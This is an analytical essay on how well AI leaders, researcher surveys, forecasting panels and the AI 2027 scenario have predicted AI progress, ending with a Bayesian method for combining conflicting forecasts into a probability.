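AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed. Its entry reads "AI writes 90% of code", gives 2025 as the target and names no company, so industry-wide figures determine whether the forecast came true. The scorecard doesn't identify who runs the site. Two language models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its grades, and Musk's company makes Grok even though the site also grades Musk. The ledger is a convenient list of claims because it links to its evidence, but its verdicts carry no authority of their own.

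### What 90% would be worth

Patel told Amodei that compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, already write "all the lines of software". AI could therefore write a large share of the lines without making engineers much more productive. Redwood guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

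Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines of code a day. Now she writes 50 and accepts 450 from an AI, so the AI writes 90% of her code. If most of the extra 400 lines are charts and test pages she could have done without, she has gained little beyond the time saved on the 50 lines she no longer writes herself.

One reader of Redwood's post objected that good companies still review code before they merge it, so the reader would be surprised if AI writing 90% of the code made engineers less than four times as productive. But good code can pass review even if nobody much needed it.

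Amodei agreed with Patel that lines of code were a weak measure, and he laid out a series of stages:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines. Anthropic was above 80% in May 2026.
2. AI writes all of the lines. Some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said this about their own code in January, according to Fortune (2026). Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, expected most of the industry to report similar figures "in the coming months".
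3. AI does 90% of software engineering tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing and writing memos. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its research tasks lasting four to eight hours.
4. AI does all of today's tasks, and engineers move on to managing the work.
5. Companies need 90% fewer software engineers. American employment of software engineers was still growing in 2026.

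Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months*, a forum post, accuses Amodei of restating one forecast with a new deadline. But the forecast in the table that he made at Davos in January 2026 was about the third and fourth stages, so it is a new and more ambitious claim. Its earliest date, July 2026, has passed, and its latest is in January 2027. Nothing OpenAI has published about its agents suggests that AI will reach those stages in the next few weeks.

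### An hour with an educated person

In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem basically like a well-educated person, even after an hour of conversation. Patel told him "You were right" when they met again in February 2026.

Nobody has settled the strict version of Amodei's prediction, which would require judges to talk for an hour without knowing whether they had a person or a machine. The best-known experiment used five-minute chats. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time when the model had been told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it had not. But Amodei was describing how capable the model would seem, and a model that gives itself away by knowing too much could still meet that description. This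 looser reading is fairer, and on it his prediction was right and on time.

Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had assumed in 2023 that a system that could talk like that would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. Besides the broad knowledge and fluent speech needed for an hour's conversation, a job requires remembering last month's mistakes and finishing tasks without supervision. Patel concluded that it was more useful to ask about the work itself, and turned to the example of his video editor.

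Amodei's definition of powerful AI is much less likely to lead to this kind of disappointment because it includes the ability to work independently for weeks. A reader who also expects diseases to be cured or offices to be empty on the day it arrives is adding a separate forecast, as Patel did.

### Altman's agents and the research intern

In his January 2025 blog post "Reflections", Altman forecast that AI agents might start working that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did start working in 2025, mostly as programmers' assistants, but it is much more doubtful that they materially changed what companies produce. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that only 9% of 400 chief executives of large companies said in October 2026 that current AI had transformed their organizations. Tim Walsh, who runs KPMG in the United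 States, blamed decades-old processes and messy data.

"Transformational" is a higher bar than Altman's "materially change". McKinsey's question about any effect on profit is closer to a fair test, and 37% of respondents reported one in 2026. By either measure, the change still hadn't reached most companies in 2026, though Altman had written only that it "may" happen in 2025.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI's goal was to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and added that the company might "totally fail". On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

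On a strict reading, OpenAI's claim to have reached its goal is hard to accept, because the agents succeeded on only 35% of half-day tasks. Help Net Security reported in September that people had stepped in on more than half of those successes, which suggests that agents finished fewer than one in five tasks without help. But human interns need help too, and the phrase "under human direction" allows for it. OpenAI set and defined the goal and decided that it had been reached, so this prediction deserves less credit than one whose success outsiders could confirm.

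### Musk's dates

Musk has kept human-level AI about a year away since 2024:

- In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years.
- In May 2024 he gave 2025 as the date for AGI.
- In late 2024, according to Gizmodo, he predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.
- In December 2025 he moved the date to 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), an anonymous blog post.
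- In January 2026 he said at Davos that it might come by the end of the year, and no later than 2027.

According to the same post, he gave Grok 5, his company's next model at the time, a 10% chance of achieving AGI. That is a usable estimate and far more cautious than his dates. The best that can be said for the forecast about 2025 is that AI overtook human mathematicians on some famous problems in 2026. His predicted date stayed a year away for two and a half years, so it is very weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

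### Better on abilities than on effects

The forecasts about AI's abilities have mostly come true, some early and others somewhat late. Altman wrote in June 2025 that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and AI then proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics, a prediction Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

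Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that most people had been too pessimistic, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. The 90% forecast roughly fits that rule, at least for Anthropic. Under the same rule, Amodei's one to three years would become one to nine, but the rule comes from near-term forecasts and may not work for longer ones.

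AI's economic effects have lagged behind its improvement. In November 2026, Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* separated the claim that AI would improve very quickly from the claim that it would transform the world. He thinks the industry has clearly been right about the first, so he finds the lack of visible growth or job losses more puzzling.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was right about the technology but wrong about the job. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons for his mistake. Faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the profession on one former student, who took the job because he didn't much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans, while other radiologists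 do a good deal more than that.

A company leader could easily make both mistakes. He knows his models well but may know very little about payroll departments or hospitals. A forecast about jobs also depends on prices, laws and customers, so someone who predicts the technology correctly can still get the effect on jobs wrong.

Revenue is an exception, because Amodei underestimated it. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold a year, and Amodei told Patel he guessed that growth would slow somewhat. If revenue had kept growing tenfold a year, it would have reached about $46 billion by September, but Todd puts it at around $65 billion. Revenue is, however, an economic effect that Amodei could watch from day to day.

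### What leaders gain and what they know

Redwood points out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his forecast was right and that AI was progressing fast. Short timelines help a company attract money, staff and attention. Agreement among the leaders isn't independent evidence. For example, when Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was a major customer for his data centers, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

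Hype doesn't explain everything company leaders say. In February, Amodei put the speedup from coding models at only 15% to 20%. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the report's private version, which gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

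So the public statement was defensible but played down the speed. This may have suited the company, because a factor of two is a warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. In both cases Anthropic's public account was convenient for the company, since Amodei overstated AI's share of the code and the report understated the acceleration.

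Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company estimated in September that its speedup was at least 1.5 times, and METR estimated 1.9 times in November after seeing the unreleased models, though its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Outsiders who saw the evidence moved toward the insiders' view, which is a good reason to take that view seriously.

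The advantage is probably only a few months. The oldest of the three models had been finished for about four months when METR published its report. A lead that short helps a lot with a forecast for next spring and much less with one for 2029. Amodei's 90% forecast was also about the near future, in the field he knew best, and it was still wrong. Full access doesn't remove the doubt either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the report had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

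### People who left

Some people have short timelines even after giving up money, which suggests that money isn't the main reason for such forecasts. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, before his shares vested according to NDTV, and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

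Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. His AI Futures Project gives some of the shortest timelines, and it reviews its own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In July they revised the figure to about 75%. No company leader in the table has published a comparable review of his own forecasts.

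This testimony rules out pay as the only explanation. Another possible explanation, which Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Fortune (2025), is that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies using them. They would still hold that belief after they left. Those who resign in public because they fear what is coming are also likely to be the ones who expect it soonest.

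Other former insiders expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had already left the company, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. LeCun, who left Meta, is also skeptical, but his new company is built on an alternative to language models, so he has something to gain from that view too.

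## The record of surveys, panels and independent forecasters

Forecasters outside the AI companies have been wrong in both directions. Leading researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level AI decades too soon. In 2025, experts and superforecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to master hard tests in mathematics and programming. Their forecasts of human-level AI are harder to judge because most of the dates they gave are still far off.

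### The first predictions

The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop among its five case studies.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines could do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating AI would be solved within a generation. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him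 in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

These researchers were extrapolating from small problems. Methods that solved toy puzzles in seconds failed on real problems because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks two moves ahead considers about 1,200 positions, and one that looks six ahead considers about 1.8 billion.

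Famous predictions also make the field look more optimistic than it was. In a rarely quoted survey from the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked dozens of computer scientists when they expected human-level AI, and most of them correctly thought it would not arrive by 2014.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year by following a few rules:

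- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

The dates in the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. About a third of the predictions labeled as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the two rejected the idea.

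The method loses a lot of information. A forecaster who was sure of 1990 and one who gave it even odds both count as "1990", although the second could be perfectly calibrated and still miss. Armstrong also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years" on his own.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' forecasts are indistinguishable from other people's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil was therefore counted as both an expert and a non-expert, and Darrach, a journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but Sarma and colleagues still cited the original finding in 2026.

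Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. This could reflect either better knowledge or the optimism that drew them to the work.

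Forecasters have tended to say "about 20 years", but the next such forecast could still be right. Someone who said 15 to 25 years in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037, which now looks quite reasonable.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude and Levent Alpöge produced a proof in November 2026, 14 years after the paper, so needing an insight isn't a reason to expect a long wait.

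### Four surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The two main questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were when machines will be able to do every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and when they will be able to do every occupation ("full automation of labor").

| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation |
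|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published its latest survey results only in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The respondents also answered before coding agents were widely used, so the 2042 estimate is old despite its recent publication.

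The date in the last column should be the same as the one before it or earlier, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. In the latest survey it is 56 years later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected AI that was better at everything to go mostly unused for several generations. It's more likely that respondents think of computer work when asked about "every task" and of surgeons and plumbers when asked about "every occupation".

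How the answers are combined matters almost as much. AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's probabilities and averages the curves. If three researchers give 90%, 10% and 5% for a certain year, the average is 35% but the median is 10%, so a few confident people can pull the average date forward. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a reanalysis of the 2023 answers that used medians, fitted more flexible curves and pooled the two questions. The reanalysis moved the 50% year from 2047 to 2073.

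These researchers have forecast ordinary programming better than breakthroughs. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model, and coding agents in 2026 seem able to do both. In December 2024 their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

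Their even-odds date for machines doing every task has also moved earlier in every survey. Good forecasts shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who expects to pick an earlier date next year should pick it now. Three moves are weak evidence of a predictable direction, since a fair coin comes up heads three times in a row one time in eight. Still, anyone using the survey today should probably expect the next date to be earlier than 2042.

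### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every few weeks or months. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked them about an AGI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AGI existed. On the assumption that it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

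The assumption makes those years earlier than they would otherwise be. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the overall chance would reach 50% only after 2050. The calculation is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

The panel's experts expected non-physical AGI later than the researchers in the December 2024 survey expected machines to do every task, including physical ones. This is although the panel had 16 more months of evidence and was forecasting an easier milestone. Part of the difference is probably due to averaging probabilities in one case and taking medians in the other.

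Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the panel's short-term forecasts with what happened. He joined the panel in August 2025 and counts himself among those who underestimated progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026; most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
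| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average was well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
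| Large effects on economic output and employment | Most: none yet | None yet |

Experts predicted AI's progress somewhat more accurately than superforecasters and the public did. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's questions.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When scores grow exponentially, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, but many people expect a gain of only two points in that time. Both mistakes lead forecasters to underestimate the speed of progress, but both can be corrected, and Todd says he had done so by the end of 2025.

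Forecasters had made the opposite error a year earlier. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, grades predictions its author registered in December 2024 for the end of 2025. The predictions were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports that forecasters overshot, though not by enough to justify a big change of view. The people and benchmarks differed from the panel's. The direction of a forecaster's error on one year's benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the next error.

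### Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people can change their forecasts at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecast for AGI shortened from about 50 years away to five as of 2025, or about 2030. By late July 2026, the median forecast of about 1,900 people for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The date had moved at least two years later while AI was improving quickly.

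The question's criteria may explain part of this. One system has to pass every test, including assembling a model car, so the date depends on whichever required ability takes longest to develop, even if others, such as mathematics, improve quickly.

A second question, on "weakly general AI", had a median of August 2028 and about 1,800 forecasters. Its tests look dated. A single system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from under 100 hours of play and pass a Turing test like those of the Loebner Prize, which has since ended. Current AI might manage most of this if somebody built and tested a system for the purpose, but there is little reason to do so. The median therefore reflects forecasters' guesses about whether anyone will try, as well as about AI progress.

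Both medians date from July 2026, so they don't reflect METR's report on Anthropic or the Riemann proof, which came out that November. Neither median is a good substitute for a forecast of powerful AI.

### How the *AI 2027* scenario has done

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast that anticipated chatbots reasoning step by step and American limits on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly, though its author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*. Alexander lists three misses. The export limits came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the wave of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo expected did not come.

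*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication the group was less sure, and Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. For example, if the scenario predicted that a score would rise 20 points in eight months and the rise took 12 months, progress was at 67% of the predicted pace. Across the measurable predictions, they put progress at about 65% of that pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

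Greenblatt judged that the scenario reaches powerful AI around September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 45 months, until January 2029, and at 75% it would take 39 months, until July 2028. Both dates fall inside Amodei's window, but the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up research dramatically, and grading the scenario on 2025 gives little evidence about that.

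The grades behind the average also varied widely. The lowest, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the graders explained in an exchange on Second Thoughts that this grade was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, the group's estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR's trial, in which programmers took longer with AI, came out after the scenario. For example, if the group had put the early speedup at 10% when it was really zero, and the speedup then rose to 10%, the graders would have recorded no progress.

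Revenue was ahead of the scenario, but the graders averaged it with company valuations, which were behind. Todd notes that the scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The group has not regraded the whole scenario since METR's November report. Instead, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. The prediction with the worst grade in early 2026 was ahead of schedule by November. AI's help did grow in those months, but such a large swing also shows how uncertain the measurements are. As late as August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, but the whole group now expects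 one in 2027.

### Greenblatt's forecast of the research speedup

Ryan Greenblatt is more skeptical than *AI 2027*, and his forecast was probably too low as well. He expected AI to make overall AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's estimates imply a figure of 1.7 for Anthropic, well above that range.

The forecast error is smaller for the industry as a whole. METR credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the same share applies to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. METR also said it would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3, in which case AI's part would be about 1.24. METR's number is an imperfect check on the forecast, since Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought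 the redacted report was "missing too much".

Greenblatt's forecast for engineers held up better. Writing for Redwood Research, he had argued that AI could speed up engineers quite a bit before it changed the overall pace of progress much. If METR is right, his main mistake was to underestimate how much of their speedup would carry over to overall progress.

### What the missed benchmarks imply for AGI dates

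Most people on the panel were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on jobs and output, but wrong about AI's test results and revenue. Assuming that next year will look much like this year could explain both results, because that assumption works well for quantities that change slowly, such as employment, and badly for those that double every few months. So the panel's success on employment doesn't show that its members understood why AI's effects would be slow.

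Forecasters' misses on benchmarks count against their AGI dates. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Someone who chose a late date because they expected slow progress should move it earlier if progress was fast.

However, Epoch AI points out that some forecasters expect rapid benchmark gains and still give late dates for AGI, because they think benchmarks measure little of what it requires. Lifland and the founders of the AI company Mechanize differ mainly on that question. Forecasters who doubt the benchmarks in this way can predict every score correctly, so high scores don't count against their late dates.

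Suppose that in August 2025 an expert expected AI to saturate FrontierMath in 2030 and AGI to follow 20 years later, in 2050. AI comes close to saturating it in September 2026. There are three ways for her to respond:

- She was wrong only about the benchmark. She keeps the 20-year gap and moves AGI to 2046.
- She was wrong about the speed of AI progress in general. Five years of expected progress took 13 months, so the remaining 20 years should take a little over four. AGI moves to early 2031.
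- She was wrong about what the benchmark measures. AI passed it without coming as close to AGI as she had expected, so she lengthens the gap and stays at 2050.

The results for work that is hard to check partly support the third response, since AI mastered contest problems while still failing at open-ended research. But it is the easiest response to abuse, because a forecaster can use it to keep any date after any surprise. An expert who chooses it should name the abilities that are still missing and say when she expects them, as Patel did with his video editor.

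To be consistent, someone who has no such list must give at least the first response. The second assumes that programming contests and running a company are the same kind of problem, which the evidence from 2026 contradicts. A reasonable correction therefore lies between the two. The experts' median should probably move into the 2030s or early 2040s, but the benchmark record alone doesn't justify moving it to 2029.

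## How to combine the forecasts into a probability

You can combine conflicting forecasts into one probability by choosing a starting figure, adjusting it for each separate piece of evidence, and lowering it if time passes and human-level AI hasn't arrived. The hard parts are choosing the starting figure and noticing when several forecasters rely on the same evidence. Deciding what to do with the probability also depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

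### The calculation

First fix the event and the date. The examples below reuse the event suggested for scoring Amodei's forecast: by February 28, 2029, an AI system can do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most fields. A forecast of something else, such as Legg's minimal AGI, can be evidence about this event, but you can't average it with forecasts of this event. Then:

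1. Choose a starting probability from past cases, without looking at current forecasts.
2. Turn it into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event won't happen. A probability of 10% becomes 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9.
3. For each piece of evidence, estimate how likely you would be to see it if the event were coming, and how likely if it weren't. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.
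4. Multiply the odds by that ratio.
5. Divide the new odds by one plus the new odds to get back to a probability.

If a piece of evidence is three times as likely when powerful AI is near as when it isn't, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't change the probability, however impressive it looks.

### Where to start

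One simple starting point treats the search for human-level AI as a series of failed tries. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after n failures the chance that at least one of the next k tries succeeds is k / (n + k + 1). The answer depends heavily on what counts as a try:

| One try is | Tries since the 1950s | Tries by February 2029 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
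| A calendar year | 70 | 2 | 3% |
| A doubling of the compute used to train the largest model | roughly 70 | about 5 | 7% |
| A dollar spent on AI | all dollars so far | at least as many again | 50% or more |

The first row gives a year of work in 1966 the same weight as a year in 2026, although far more people and computers are now involved. The last row assumes that spending another dollar now is as likely to bring success as spending the first one was, which can't be right if researchers find the easy ideas first. Laplace's rule also implies an even chance of success on the first try, which is far too high for the researchers of 1956. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used a version with a much lower chance for the first try. He got about 8% for AGI by 2036, and thought reasonable assumptions could give anything from 1% to 18%.

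A more ambitious approach estimates how much compute human-level AI needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra did this in her 2020 report, Biological Anchors, which used the human brain as a guide and gave a median forecast of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, so the report may not change the views of readers who start with different views of the brain.

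Such errors matter less when compute grows quickly. A target that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast date by about three years if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and by nearly five if it grows 4.5-fold. Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve was much too low, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten wondered whether social pressure to give a respectable date had influenced the result. The reply was that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left her little room to adjust the number.

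People also disagree about which past technologies resemble AI. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Researchers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. A forecaster who thinks AI companies have a working method and need only scale it up will pick fission, while one who thinks a basic idea is missing will pick fusion, so the comparison largely reflects what the forecaster already believes.

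People replying on Astral Codex Ten have the same argument. Some point out that extending trends has worked well for computer chips, solar panels and American economic output. One calculates that if AI is equally likely to progress slower than its trend, on trend or faster, the chance of AGI within five to ten years is about two-thirds. Critics answer that funding for AI has collapsed twice before, and that a third "AI winter" could delay AGI by decades.

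The two sides also disagree about how much a collapse would matter. One commenter guessed at a delay of a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centers and carry on. Another replied that nobody would build new chip factories after a crash, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. That would be a serious problem for forecasts that depend on this growth. No calculation can settle which comparison is right, so it's best to run the method from two or three starting points. The examples below start at 10%.

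### What a chief executive's claim is worth

Suppose the head of an AI company says powerful AI is one to three years away. If that were true, he would say so 90% of the time. If it were false, he might still say so 60% of the time, because he sincerely believes it or because he hopes it is true and gains when others believe it. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so his forecast raises a prior probability of 10% to only about 14%.

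The second number makes nearly all the difference:

| Chance he would say it if it were false | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% |

Someone who starts at 10% and moves to Amodei's even odds on his word alone is assuming that he would make this forecast only about one time in ten if it were false.

A claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's own interests. If the same executive said powerful AI was more than ten years away, he would be discouraging his own investors. He might say that 10% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. His statement would then lower the chance of arrival by 2029 from 10% to about 2%.

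A forecaster's record is a better guide to the second number than guesses about their motives. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten reported guessing at motives repeatedly and finding it easy to justify but "actively misleading", compared with looking at what people had said and how it turned out. Motives can also push either way. A researcher, for example, may choose a late date to avoid sounding foolish. Musk has said since 2024 that human-level AI is about a year away, so he would evidently say it whether or not it was true, and his ratio is close to 1. Amodei has been early on some forecasts and about right on others, so his ratio should be higher than Musk's.

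### Evidence that outsiders have checked

An executive can repeat a claim regardless of what the company's models can do, but can't as easily get independent investigators to confirm it from the company's data. Independent confirmation is therefore less likely than the claim alone if powerful AI isn't due soon. Suppose investigators would have a 60% chance of finding that AI had doubled the pace of a company's research if powerful AI were due by 2029, and a 20% chance if it weren't. The finding would be three times as likely in the first case, so it would raise a 10% probability of powerful AI by 2029 to 25%.

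METR's work at Anthropic is evidence of this kind, with two weaknesses. It measured how fast models were improving, which is compatible with powerful AI arriving in the 2030s, so the second number above is 20% rather than 2%. Anthropic's redactions could also hide a mistake. If allowing for that raises the 20% to 30%, the ratio falls to 2 and the result to 18%.

If the executive based his forecast on the same internal data, multiplying by 1.5 as well as by 3 would count that data twice. Given the data, he might make the forecast 95% of the time if it were correct and 90% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 1.06. His forecast would then raise the probability only from 25% to 26%.

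### Ten forecasters and one chart

Outsiders' forecasts have the same problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with positively correlated errors are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The formula for counting overlapping forecasting questions also works for people, with r as the correlation between their errors. However many forecasters you add, they never amount to more than 1/r independent ones.

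Suppose ten people each started at 10%, studied METR's chart, and moved to 25%. Each reports evidence with a ratio of 3.

| Correlation between their errors | Worth this many independent forecasters | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

The first row comes from multiplying by 3 ten times, which is plainly wrong for people who read the same chart. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how experts' opinions depend on each other when they share information. Since nobody knows the correlation in practice, a workable substitute is to list what each forecaster relies on, group those who name the same main evidence, and make one adjustment per group.

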